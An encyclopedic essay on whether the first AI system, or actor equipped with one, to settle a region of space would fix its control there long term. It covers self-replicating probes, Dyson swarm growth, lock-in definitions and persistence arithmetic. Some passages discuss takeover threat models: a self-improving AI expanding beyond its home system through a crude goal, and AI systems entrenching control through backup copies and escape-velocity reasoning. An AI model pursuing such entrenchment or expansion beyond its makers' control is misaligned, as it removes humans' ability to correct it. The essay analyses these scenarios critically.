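# Whether the first advanced AI to reach a region of space fixes its long-run control

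## How an AI system could spread through space

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and the far future argue that the first AI system to occupy a region of space, or the first group of people equipped with one, will decide what happens there for as long as anyone uses the region. A region here is a bounded volume with usable matter and energy, from a single planetary system to a cluster of galaxies. Control of a region is the power to decide how its matter and energy are used, and to stop anyone else from deciding. Nobody has built a machine that could take over even a single asteroid, so the debate relies on calculation, simulation and argument.

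The debate grew out of an older one about why no extraterrestrials had turned up on Earth. Astronomers began asking this in the 1970s, and the answers soon came to depend on the self-replicating probe, an automated spacecraft that uses local material to build industry and copies of itself.

### Distances and the speed limit

A light year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometers. The Milky Way, our galaxy, is a disc of at least a hundred billion stars. Andromeda is the nearest large galaxy to ours, and the Virgo cluster is the nearest big gathering of galaxies.

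| Trip | Time for light or radio | Time at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sun to Neptune | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 25 million years |
| Milky Way to the Virgo cluster | 60 million years | 600 million years |

Signals can travel at most at the speed of light, and ships must travel slower. The time a signal takes to cross a distance, called the light delay, matters as much as travel time in what follows. An operator on Earth who sends a question to a machine at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for the answer. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler estimates in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that present rockets would take 40,000 years to reach that star. Most of the calculations below assume that ships travel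 at a tenth of light speed, which no spacecraft has come near.

Cosmic expansion limits how far an AI system could spread. Gravity holds our own small group of galaxies together, but the space between clusters of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate. A traveler leaving now could never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the reachability horizon. In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Jay Olson puts this distance at about 16 billion light years, as distances stand today, for a probe moving at nearly the speed of light. He adds that seven in eight of the galaxies such a probe can reach will never be able to send a message back. The outward trip and the reply together can cover only about 16 billion light years, measured the same way, so a reply can get home only from within about 8 billion light years. A sphere of that radius holds one eighth of the reachable volume.

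These figures assume that the acceleration continues as it is now. Its presumed cause is dark energy, but physicists do not know what dark energy is or how its contribution might change over time, according to Scientific American.

### What the probe has to do

By 1948, as *From Idea to Reality* recounts, the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed a general abstract design for a machine that copies itself. The machine carries a coded description of itself. One part builds a new machine from the description, and another part copies the description into the new machine so that it can do the same. Many writers call self-copying spacecraft von Neumann probes after him.

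A spacecraft that works this way has to get through six stages, and they are not equally far from anything people can do today.

1. It has to travel. Known physics permits a tenth of light speed, but at that speed a one-gram pebble hits with the energy of about 100 tons of TNT. Drake (1985) took up the suggestion that unseen particles a centimeter or so across might make fast interstellar flight lethal, and noted that the many studies of meteors do not support it. No craft has tested the point.

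2. It has to slow down, which is expensive. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, worked out the fuel. A ship of mass $M$ at a tenth of light speed has a kinetic energy of about $0.005\,Mc^2$. Fusing a mass $F$ of hydrogen releases about $0.007\,Fc^2$, and Hart supposed that a third of this ends up as motion of the ship, which gives $F = 2.14\,M$. Ship and fuel together then weigh $3.14\,M$. But the fuel for braking has to come up to speed too, so the factor of 3.14 applies twice, and the ship sets out at $9.88\,M$, carrying about nine times its own weight in fuel. The physics is sound. The fusion rocket does not exist.

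3. It has to mine. Tipler has the probe use asteroids, which he takes to be present in almost all star systems. Space agencies do plan to use local material on the Moon and elsewhere, though Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, who is keen on the whole idea, counts these plans only as early precursors.

4. It has to build industry. Engineers call the difficulty here closure: the probe's factory must be able to make every part and every tool that the factory itself contains, out of what lies around. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial introducing a journal issue on the subject, describes a scheme by the space engineer Alex Ellery that relies on 3D printing and falls back on electric motors and vacuum tubes as the key parts to make from asteroid material. That may ease closure for the machinery. It does less for the computer.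 A probe that needs a capable AI also needs hardware to run each copy on, and today's AI chips come out of some of the most elaborate factories on Earth.

5. It has to copy itself, software included. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, argued that a machine which needs a well-stocked environment still counts as self-reproducing, since people also need air, water and ready-made proteins. True enough, but an asteroid is a poor stockroom.

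6. It has to launch the copies. The energy is modest: Ivliev calculates 12.5 gigawatt-hours to bring a 10-kilogram probe to one percent of light speed, about what falls as sunlight on a square kilometer near Earth in nine hours. A tenth of light speed takes a hundred times more. The launcher is another matter. Ellery's scheme has the probe build a large array of lasers and a giant lens to push sails out of the system.

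Nothing in known physics forbids any of the six, and living things do the middle ones all the time. Olson's example is the insects he scrapes off his windshield, which are flying machines that find resources and reproduce. Insects are fair proof that self-copying machinery is possible. They are weaker evidence that engineers can design it, and weaker still that engineers can design a version that starts from bare rock, because insects live off other organisms that have already made the molecules they need.

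If the replication cycle works, the number of probes soon stops limiting the spread. The 2022 editorial gives Ellery's figure of 24 generations to fill the Galaxy in about a million years, with no probe making more than 48 offspring. These figures fit a model in which each probe makes two copies per generation and keeps working, so the population triples each generation and reaches $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion, roughly one probe per star. After the first few generations, the pace depends on how fast the probes travel and how long each one stops to build.

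Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization able to settle other stars could also cross the much greater distances to other galaxies. Olson agrees that the space between galaxies is gentler on a spacecraft because it contains less gas and dust. But the craft would have to stay intact through millions of years of coasting, and no engineer has experience with anything like that.

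### Why machines would go instead of people

Hart envisioned ships with crews who might sleep through the trip, live for thousands of years, or raise several generations on board. He listed robots with frozen embryos among the "highly speculative" options. Later writers have mostly considered machines more plausible than crews. A crewed ship needs life support, medicine, heavy shielding and a society that holds together for decades or centuries. Ivliev argues that a machine can be small and slow and can lie dormant, and that nine in ten machines can fail if the sender launches enough of them.

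The machine has to be an AI because of the light delay. Nobody on Earth can steer a mining robot using camera pictures that are four years old. The robot must find a suitable asteroid, repair what breaks and cope with whatever its designers failed to foresee, all on its own. Tipler therefore assumed programs of about human intelligence. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, also treats a sufficiently capable AI as a requirement, but doubts that language models are the right kind, because they do not learn by sensing and moving in the physical world. This requirement connects the old question about probes to the new one about control, because whatever arrives at a distant star will make its own decisions for years at a stretch.

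### Energy and the Kardashev classes

An arriving system's next steps would depend mostly on energy, and nearly all the energy in easy reach is starlight. The Sun gives off about $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, and less than a billionth of that hits Earth. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for such structures by their waste heat. Single solar collectors in orbit are ordinary technology, but a swarm would require taking apart asteroids, moons or planets for material, and every proposal for doing this relies on machines that build more machines. Ellery reports that several searches with infrared satellites have produced no confirmed find, though natural dust around a star can look much the same as a swarm.

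The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations in 1964 by the power they use. Ellery gives the scale as

$$K = \tfrac{1}{10}\log_{10} W - 0.6$$

with $W$ in watts. A Type I civilization uses $10^{16}$ watts, a Type II $10^{26}$, which is about the output of a star, and a Type III $10^{36}$, about that of a galaxy. Humanity uses some 20 trillion watts and comes out at 0.73. The decimal makes the gap look small. A full swarm around the Sun would supply about 20 trillion times what people use now.

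### Where the claim came from

Hart started from the fact that there are no beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called Fact A. If a civilization sent ships to its nearest stars at a tenth of light speed, and the colonies sent ships in turn, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with pauses between voyages. The Galaxy is some 10 billion years old, so a civilization with a head start of even a few million years should have reached Earth already. Hart argued that explanations such as a preference for contemplation or self-destruction have to hold for every civilization at every moment of its history, since one exception is enough to fill the Galaxy. He concluded that humanity is probably the first civilization in the Galaxy.

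Tipler's 1980 version replaced the colonists with self-replicating machines, so a sender would pay for only one probe, and its copies would spread through the Galaxy. He estimated that this would take up to 300 million years with rockets like ours. His 2007 restatement gives 100 million years, or a few million at a tenth of light speed.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1981 with a model in which settlement spreads something like a diffusing gas, far more slowly than Hart's steady frontier. They later argued that a prudent civilization would not build self-copying probes, because probes that copy without restraint could become an infection of the Galaxy, according to Ivliev's summary of their paper. Sagan also held that advanced civilizations would stop such machines from spreading, according to a letter by Tipler in The New York Review of Books.

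The danger is real, but Hart's point about exceptions weakens it as an explanation of the empty sky. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, adds that the danger is an argument only against probes whose instructions are bad or mutate easily. Ellery has proposed a counter that wipes a probe's memory after a set number of copies, modeled on the mechanism that limits how often a living cell divides. Cancer cells get around that mechanism, so the comparison is not wholly reassuring, and according to the 2022 editorial, further layers of protection have yet to be explored.

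Under Sagan's remedy, a civilization would also need something of its own waiting wherever other civilizations' probes might land, in order to stop them. Olson's essay argues that even people who wanted to keep the universe free of life would therefore have to launch probes, to deny others a foothold. Someone's probes would then be present either way, and the remaining question would be who decides what happens there.

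One possible outcome is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that is strong enough to prevent threats to its own position. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. The spread of Tipler's probes would not by itself create a singleton, and Tipler thought the speed of light rules out any government of a galaxy.

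Olson's 2015 paper makes the boldest claim about resources. He argues that launching takes only one probe, so even if most advanced civilizations stay at home, those that choose to expand aggressively "will end up controlling essentially all of the resources of the universe." His cosmological model assumes this rather than deriving it. He also assumes that all expanding civilizations have already reached the limits of technology, so nobody ever takes over a region that someone else has filled. This second assumption matters at least as much here, because it means the paper assumes that first occupants keep what they hold and is not evidence for it.

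He has also changed his view of AI's role. In 2015 he listed an accident as one possible cause of expansion, in which a self-improving AI has a crude goal that gives it no reason to stop at the edge of its home system. In the later essay he finds this unlikely, because an instruction confining an AI to a small region should be fairly easy to write, and he expects small, secretive groups of people to launch instead. He offers no test of either view.

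Interest rose again in 2025 and 2026, partly because some of the required technologies are now funded. Ellery expects self-replicating machinery in the near term and practical interstellar propulsion within half a century, and he says the first mover in the Galaxy gets access without competition. Ivliev, an independent researcher, points to orbital computing in a preprint. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory with most of its output meant for orbit. In June SpaceX showed a design for a data-center satellite of about 120 kilowatts, ahead of an application to fly up to a million of them. Ivliev calls these plans commercial ambitions, not engineering results. They would put a lot of computing hardware in orbit, but all of it would be made on Earth.

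Recent authors disagree about whether a capable AI would choose to spread through space. Sergey Popov, in a 2026 article that Ivliev discusses, argues that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would have little reason to expand for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that spreading quietly is a sensible way to manage risk and preserve knowledge. Popov's argument rules out expansion only if it holds for every such AI. Hart raised the same objection in 1975 to the idea that aliens stay home because they prefer contemplation.

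## The first-mover argument and what it means for control to be fixed

Olson assumed in a 2015 model that whoever fills a region keeps it. The first-mover argument is an attempt to justify that assumption, and it has four premises.

1. Some system reaches the region's resources first, far enough ahead of any rival for the lead to be useful.
2. That system can keep out or absorb later arrivals at a cost it can bear.
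3. Its goals survive growth, copying and distance.
4. It does not trade or give the region away so freely that the starting position stops mattering.

If all four hold, the first system to arrive decides what happens to the region's matter and energy for as long as anyone uses them.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a short version of this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He supposes that star systems are defense-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than taking it, and that settlers claim them on a "finders keepers" basis. The groups with the most power at the start of settlement could then keep that power indefinitely, because they would hold essentially all resources. In his version, the owners may be people, who use AI to live indefinitely or to design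 heirs who share their values. MacAskill calls lasting defense-dominance plausible but does not show that it would happen.

### What happens if one premise fails

If several AIs reach a region at about the same time, so that none has a useful lead, each may still be able to hold the part it landed on. The split could last forever even though no single AI decided the region's future. Whether the first-mover argument holds also depends heavily on how large a region we mean. It can fail for a galaxy with ten thousand separate settlers but hold for every planetary system in it, because each system may have its own first mover.

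If the first arrival cannot keep others out, arriving first helps only by giving it time to build. A thousand years of mining and construction would help it in a fight, but control of the region goes to whoever is strongest, who may later lose it to someone stronger.

If goals drift, descendants of the first arrival may run the region for purposes its makers would have hated. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would affect the stability of institutions. It describes an extreme case in which Darwinian pressure drives spreading life toward whatever reproduces best. It would then hardly matter who came first, because every lineage would end up with much the same goals.

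Trade does little to weaken the first-mover argument, because an owner who sells a star system gets something in return. Ordinary sales therefore change the form of the advantage without destroying it. The starting position stops mattering only if owners give regions away or some rule redistributes them.

Even if all four premises are true, it may matter little who reaches the region first, because rival first movers might do the same things with it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that most humans might end up with fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough. In that case the region would still have a permanent controller, but its future would be about the same whoever that was.

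### First at what?

Different actors may be the first to start building industry, the first to launch and the first to arrive. Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is mostly about starting first, and Stone worries most about an actor that begins a Dyson swarm before anyone else. He sees three successive chances for one actor to take control of civilization's long-term course, first by dominating Earth, then the Sun's energy, then the Galaxy. If one actor succeeds on Earth, there may be no competition for other stars.

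Military planners have the same trouble with the term. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a report for the research organization RAND, sort first moves into four types:

- being first to innovate and invest, which pays off over years or decades
- being first to reveal a capability, usually to deter a rival
- being first to maneuver into a good position
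- being first to employ a weapon, which can pay off within hours

Settling an empty star system is closest to a maneuver, since the settler takes up a position without attacking anyone. It would also need decades of investment, which a rival could respond to long before any ship left.

Their definition of advantage is more useful here than the list. They measure the gain from moving first against what the same actor would have got by waiting, not against the rival's position. An actor can therefore be far ahead of everyone and gain nothing by moving first, or gain by moving first and still lose, though by less. In game theory, they explain, a first-mover advantage exists when a player does better by moving first than by moving simultaneously, where "simultaneously" means without knowing the other's move, even if the moves happen at different times. By that definition, light delay makes many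 interstellar moves simultaneous. If two civilizations 1,000 light years apart launch toward the same star within 1,000 years of each other, neither can see the other's launch before making its own. The later one therefore cannot decide to give way, or study the earlier design and improve on it.

McClintock and colleagues also stress that such advantages often fade. The United States revealed stealth aircraft in 1980, and Russia and China have since built similar planes and found ways to make the original ones less effective. Armies now jam the satellite navigation that the United States fielded first. These cases involve near-equals competing for a few decades on one planet, so they are poor evidence about a head start of ten thousand years, but they are still a reason not to assume that a large initial lead will last.

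### What "fixed" means

One natural definition is that an outcome is fixed when nobody can change it. The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in roughly this way in 2020, as the point where key aspects of civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it requires deciding who can make a change. For example, it is unclear whether an AI can carry out a reform if it has every power needed to do so but never will, because its makers built it to dislike the reform.

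Their Forethought report instead defines lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer possibilities have any real probability afterwards. These probabilities are the ones a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilizations like ours. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition. In another of their examples, many independent groups send settlers into space in different directions, and coordination among all of them becomes permanently impossible, which locks in the absence of a single controller.

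They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They count lock-in that lasts at least millions of years and makes a real difference to how good the future is, even if it ends when Earth's descendants meet aliens after a billion years.

The LessWrong post *What is lock in* collects other definitions, including an earlier one by Riedel that requires a singleton with stable values. That is too narrow for our purposes, because a system could control one star forever and have no power over the next.

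MacAskill calls the uncertainty definition the best he knows of but still prefers to drop the term "lock-in". The term suggests a trap with no exit, so it leaves out powerful people who could change course but never do, which he regards as one of the central cases. Defining lock-in as a state that persists does not work either, because a society might go through booms and busts forever without staying the same for long. Similarly, the United States or China might come to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence and then change its form of government many times, and which country it was could still matter a great deal. The uncertainty definition also leaves no clear boundary between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence, because no one can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

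MacAskill's own term is persistent path-dependence. An effect counts if it could easily have failed to happen, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. Path-dependence comes in degrees, and in Forethought's essay MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century. That is a personal judgment, and others could reasonably put the figure much higher or lower.

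The two accounts can be combined into one definition. An event fixes control of a region if (a) far fewer actors have a real chance of controlling the region in the long run after the event than before it, when several did, and (b) this reduction lasts for a large part of the time that anyone uses the region. The definition can omit MacAskill's condition about value, because a region can have a permanent controller without anyone knowing whether that is good.

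It also helps to ask what the first arrival has a hold on:

- It occupies a region if it has working machines there.
- It excludes others if it can stop them from using the place.
- It governs if it decides what everything in the region does.
- Its values persist if the region goes on serving its original goals, whoever is in charge.

Control here means the power to decide and to stop others from deciding, so it consists of governing and excluding. An actor can exclude others from a region without occupying it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant institution on Earth might have to block unauthorized space travel, and such an institution would exclude everyone from the stars without occupying any. Values can also last after the people who held them stop governing. The framers of the United States Constitution no longer govern anything, but MacAskill, who cares much more about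 which values last than about which regime does, notes that some of their values have persisted for about 250 years in modified form. Evidence that values last is therefore not automatically evidence that control does.

### Four hard cases

A ruler might arrive first, govern for ten thousand years and then hand the region to an assembly of its inhabitants. The ruler's control would not have lasted, but whether the arrival would have fixed anything depends on how likely the handover was from the beginning. MacAskill accepts that a dictatorship leaves many futures open, because the dictator may cede power or change their mind. He still counts its creation as clearly path-dependent, since dictators tend to entrench themselves and never have to listen to opposing arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would say that such a regime is stable against everything except one person's decisions. The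 arrival would have given the ruler the power to decide the region's future without determining what the ruler would choose.

It is harder to say whether control is fixed when copies diverge. Suppose the first arrival fills a galaxy with copies of itself, and over a hundred million years these come to want different things. Its descendants still hold every star, and a different first arrival would have left different descendants, so the arrival did fix who occupies the galaxy. It fixed the occupants' values only if their goals stay within a range that a rival's copies would have been unlikely to reach.

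MacAskill writes, in both the essay and its summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that the starting distribution of star systems would strongly influence the final one even after trades and gifts. That seems right for wealth, but it is less clear for control of any particular region. If the buyer who most wanted a certain star would have bought it from whoever got there first, the order of arrival affected who got paid but not who ended up controlling the star.

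If an occupant loses a region after a thousand years, its arrival did not fix long-run control there, because a thousand years is only a millionth of a billion years. It may still have fixed control elsewhere, since in that time its probes, travelling at a tenth of light speed, could reach every star within 100 light years.

### The arithmetic of persistence

How small does the risk of losing control have to be? Let $p$ be the chance of losing control in a century, and suppose that it is the same in every century. The chance of still being in control after $n$ centuries is

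$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Even if an occupant's risk of losing control is only 0.01% per century, its chance of keeping control for a million years (10,000 centuries) is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. Its chance of keeping control for ten million years is about one in 22,000. To have an even chance of keeping control for a billion years, its risk would have to be about one in 14 million per century.

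Ord's estimate of the risk to humanity from natural disasters is also about one in 10,000 per century. The Forethought report argues that a civilization of machines would be much safer from such disasters. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the Sun for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel in the meantime. But natural disasters are only one of the risks an occupant has to survive, and removing one risk does not help much when the others are bigger. The report mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, then still unpublished, which found that abolishing aging would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

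The arithmetic also favors permanence in one respect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Each time a region changes hands, the new holder gets a chance to make its control permanent. A constant risk of losing control therefore counts mainly against the first occupant keeping the region permanently, and much less against some occupant eventually doing so.

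### Lock-in escape velocity

The first occupant therefore needs its risk of losing control to keep falling. MacAskill describes a way this could happen, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. The leaders of a world government entrench themselves well enough that they will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make a further 20 years in power very likely, then use those 20 to make a further 40 very likely, and so on.

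Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had earlier made the similar point that an institution does not have to secure all its stability at the start, have all the technology, or even know yet what it wants to preserve. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill notes that the process can also work for people who want to keep the future open. A government might pause AI development for a month to think, then keep extending the pause for as long as it needs more time.

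The argument's weak point is the phrase "very likely", because the rulers have to get through every period. If the first period lasts 10 years and each one is twice as long as the last, it takes 17 periods to reach a million years and 27 to reach a billion. The table compares a constant risk per century with three versions of MacAskill's process, each starting with a 10-year period.

| Risk of losing control | Still in control after a million years | After a billion years |
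|---|---|---|
| 0.01% in every century | 37% | practically 0 |
| 10% in every period, with periods doubling in length | 17% | 6% |
| 1% in every period, with periods doubling in length | 84% | 76% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each period as in the one before | 81% | 81% |

Making each period twice as long as the one before makes an enormous difference over a billion years. But even rulers with a 90% chance of surviving each period, which most people would call very likely, have probably fallen within 1,300 years. To have a real chance of lasting forever, they also need the risk per period to shrink, as it does in the last row.

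The Forethought report argues that AI could remove or weaken each of the main causes of state collapse in the past, which it lists as invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and revolt. For example, an AI system can keep backup copies of itself, and loyal machines would not stage coups. The report acknowledges that it cannot rule out every source of drifting goals. It still considers it more likely than not that, aliens aside, a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

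There is no historical example of the process running to completion. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and the Aztec empire about a century. The paper argues that past failures are weak evidence about a world in which their causes are gone. That is reasonable, but it means the case for escape velocity rests on argument alone.

The idea is also harder to apply in space, because MacAskill's example is a world government, which has no rivals outside its borders. The occupant of a star system may have several. It cannot stop them from inventing things, and it cannot see what they are doing until years afterwards. Its internal risks might fall steadily while the danger from outside stays the same or grows. The outside danger would shrink if everyone reached the limits of technology and defense required few resources at those limits, but proponents of the argument would have to establish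 both.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt a locked-in future, but they add that contact would change little if nobody could threaten territory someone else already held. They also cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years cosmic expansion will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. A single institution that controlled its whole cluster of galaxies by then would never face outside interference again. It would have a 50% chance of lasting that long if its risk of losing control stayed constant at about one in two billion per century.

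Hanson's other complaint is that MacAskill's argument requires one power to take over everywhere and impose its will forever, and that the only proposed route that seems capable of this is a single AI improving itself explosively. MacAskill's later essay offers an answer, because if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, many separate owners could each be secure in their own. A reader of his summary asked whether immortal owners with conflicting values would fight until natural selection took over again. They would if they could take star systems from one another, so MacAskill's answer to Hanson works only if an occupant can keep later arrivals out.

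## Whether one actor could shut the others out of the solar system

The solar system is the first region that anyone could try to hold against later arrivals. The contenders would all start from the same planet, with light delays of hours at most, so they could watch and obstruct each other far better than rivals at different stars. They would compete for sunlight, and whoever captured most of it could also launch the most probes to other stars. A first mover might win by growing too fast for anyone to catch up, or by keeping everyone else from leaving Earth.

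### How a swarm would build itself

*Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, provides the usual starting point, a schedule for taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm. Work begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space. Factories there turn half of the rock into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam power back to the planet so that more machines can dig. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight ends up as usable power at Mercury, a tenth of this power goes into lifting rock, and turning a load of rock into working collectors takes five years.

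These assumptions are enough to work out how strong the feedback is. A square meter of collector near Mercury receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight, of which 300 go into lifting. A kilogram of rock needs about nine megajoules to escape from Mercury, so in five years the square meter lifts about five tonnes. Half of that, at 3.9 kilograms per square meter, makes some 670 square meters of new collector, or 134 for each year of work. But the collectors that start up today come from rock lifted five years ago, when the swarm was smaller. The growth rate $r$ therefore has to satisfy

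$$r = 134\,e^{-5r}$$

which gives about 0.98 per year. The swarm doubles roughly every eight months. Jordan Stone, who relies on this schedule in the post on three stages of competition, treats the five-year delay as if it were the doubling time, which makes the process look about seven times slower than it is.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that completely dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. Growing from one square kilometer to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. A swarm at a thousandth of its final size is ten doublings from the end, so more than 80% of the building time has passed.

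Stone writes that even this thousandth would generate 700,000,000 times more energy than Earth. That number is wrong whether "Earth" means the sunlight that reaches the planet or the power that people use. A thousandth of the Sun's output is $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ watts, which is about 2 million times the sunlight reaching Earth and about 20 billion times human power use. The argument still holds, because any of these ratios would mean far more energy than an economy on Earth has.

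Heat is a more serious problem for the schedule. Lifting all of Mercury takes $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules. If that is a tenth of the energy beamed to the planet, the rest comes to about $1.6 \times 10^{31}$ joules, and most of it turns into heat. Spread over the last four years, that is 1.7 billion watts for every square meter of Mercury's surface. To radiate that much heat, the surface would have to be at about 13,000 degrees, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a worry about the planet's core. They also write that the details matter little as long as the feedback works. This holds for the size of the first array, since starting with a tenth of the panels adds only a little over two years, but not for heat, which limits how fast the work can go.

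Asteroids would ease the problem because they have hardly any gravity to lift material against, and thousands of separate bodies can shed heat more easily than one planet. A swarm might also need much less metal than Mercury contains. Half the planet would make an iron sheet half a millimeter thick around the whole Sun, and according to the paper, the real mirrors would probably be films some 500 times thinner, supported by struts.

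Stone expects builders to use asteroids and thinks construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. When a commenter asked where the range came from, Stone cited an unpublished rework of the Mercury model and said to take the figures as a subjective opinion.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two actors build swarms from equal beginnings and both double their collectors every $D$ years, but one starts $L$ years earlier. By the time the second starts, the first is already $2^{L/D}$ times larger, and it stays that many times larger for as long as both keep growing. When they run out of sunlight or material, the leader's share is

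$$\frac{2^{L/D}}{1 + 2^{L/D}}$$

A head start of one doubling gives the leader a 67% share, and five doublings give it 97%. The effect of a lead measured in years therefore depends heavily on how fast the machines copy themselves.

| Head start | Share if swarms double every month | Every 8 months | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 year | 99.98% | 74% | 53% |
| 5 years | practically 100% | 99.5% | 67% |

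Stone expresses the same advantage as the cost of catching up. The leader's collectors cover about 80 times their initial area after four years and about 150 times after five. If the leader began with $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might be unable to build and launch that much hardware even with the money.

These multipliers are only illustrations. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months, which would give about 240-fold growth after five years, not 150. The multipliers also don't fit the five-year delay if they are counted from the first array, because none of the new collectors would be running by year four.

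The formula also depends heavily on both sides growing at the same rate. A leader with a head start of five doublings should end up with 97%, but if the follower grows 10% faster, it draws level after the leader's 55th doubling, about when the swarm is complete. Followers often have a reason to grow faster, since they can copy designs that the leader had to invent.

An actor could control most of the Sun's output without shutting the others out. A rival left with 26% of that output would still have about five trillion times the power humanity uses today. To exclude that rival, the leader would have to turn its surplus energy into military force. Stone suggests lasers and missiles but says it is unclear exactly how this would work. In Stone's example, the leader has about five times the follower's energy after 36 years, or 83% of the total. That would give the leader a strong advantage in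 a fight but would not guarantee victory.

Stone also points out that collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out, so competitors might race inward until their equipment could no longer stand the heat. This could well leave one owner, though not necessarily the first mover. A latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could build inside the leader's orbit and take its light.

### Would rivals wait?

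Every row of the table assumes that the second actor does nothing while the first one grows. A commenter on Stone's post doubts this. Technology for building self-copying industry in space would presumably work on Earth too, and everyone who has it will be racing to expand from the first day. Because a one-year gap would be decisive, nobody with the technology would allow one. The commenter compares doing nothing in that situation to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

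Stone replies that a weaker country could still overtake the leaders by putting everything into space while they build up industry at home. It might already own mines and factories in orbit, for instance, or be willing to invest on a scale others would consider reckless, or its rivals might be too busy surviving to spare the resources. These are all possible, but the rivals would have very capable AI advisers by then, and the formula above is simple. If a country stayed out of the race, it would more likely be because it couldn't join than because it didn't know about the race.

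A second commenter doubts that the race would get as far as space, because Earth has so much room for growth that someone could gain a decisive lead before launching anything. Stone partly agrees, guessing that about 70% of the long-term future gets decided on Earth and 30% in the contest for the Sun. If the outcome is decided on Earth, the actor that matters is the first to pull ahead there.

The third objection is that the technology barely exists. One commenter compares today's researchers trying to build a self-copying factory that dominates the asteroid belt to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery plant. Building such a factory quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo program, which nobody could keep secret. Stone is only about 20% confident that anyone could disguise a swarm as an asteroid mine, and thinks the disguise would not last long.

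*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a reply to the first half of this objection. It estimates that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. A century of technological progress might then fit into a decade. The estimate extrapolates current trends, and the same paper expects a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive. Developing a factory that can copy itself in a vacuum, from rock that nobody has processed before, would probably require such experiments. The point about secrecy holds whether or not progress is this fast.

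### Outgrowing everyone on Earth first

Tom Davidson considers the same race on Earth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He notes that ordinary exponential growth doesn't increase a leading country's relative lead. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will always be eight times the size.

That changes if growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger. Davidson thinks this could happen once AI and robots do all the work, because output could then pay for more workers, who produce more output. He admits that most economists expect no great acceleration. His model is

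$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's starting size and $k$ sets the pace. Say that one country starts with 60 units of output and another with 40. By the time the first country's output runs off to infinity, the second has only tripled, to 120. Real output can't become infinite, but the larger country gets very far ahead before physical limits stop it.

Trade among other countries raises the share of world output that one country needs to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, and if the other three quarters trade with one another, they form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half. Davidson thinks whoever leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons that a comparable rise would bring the United States to about 70%.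 A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but the figure works if US output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

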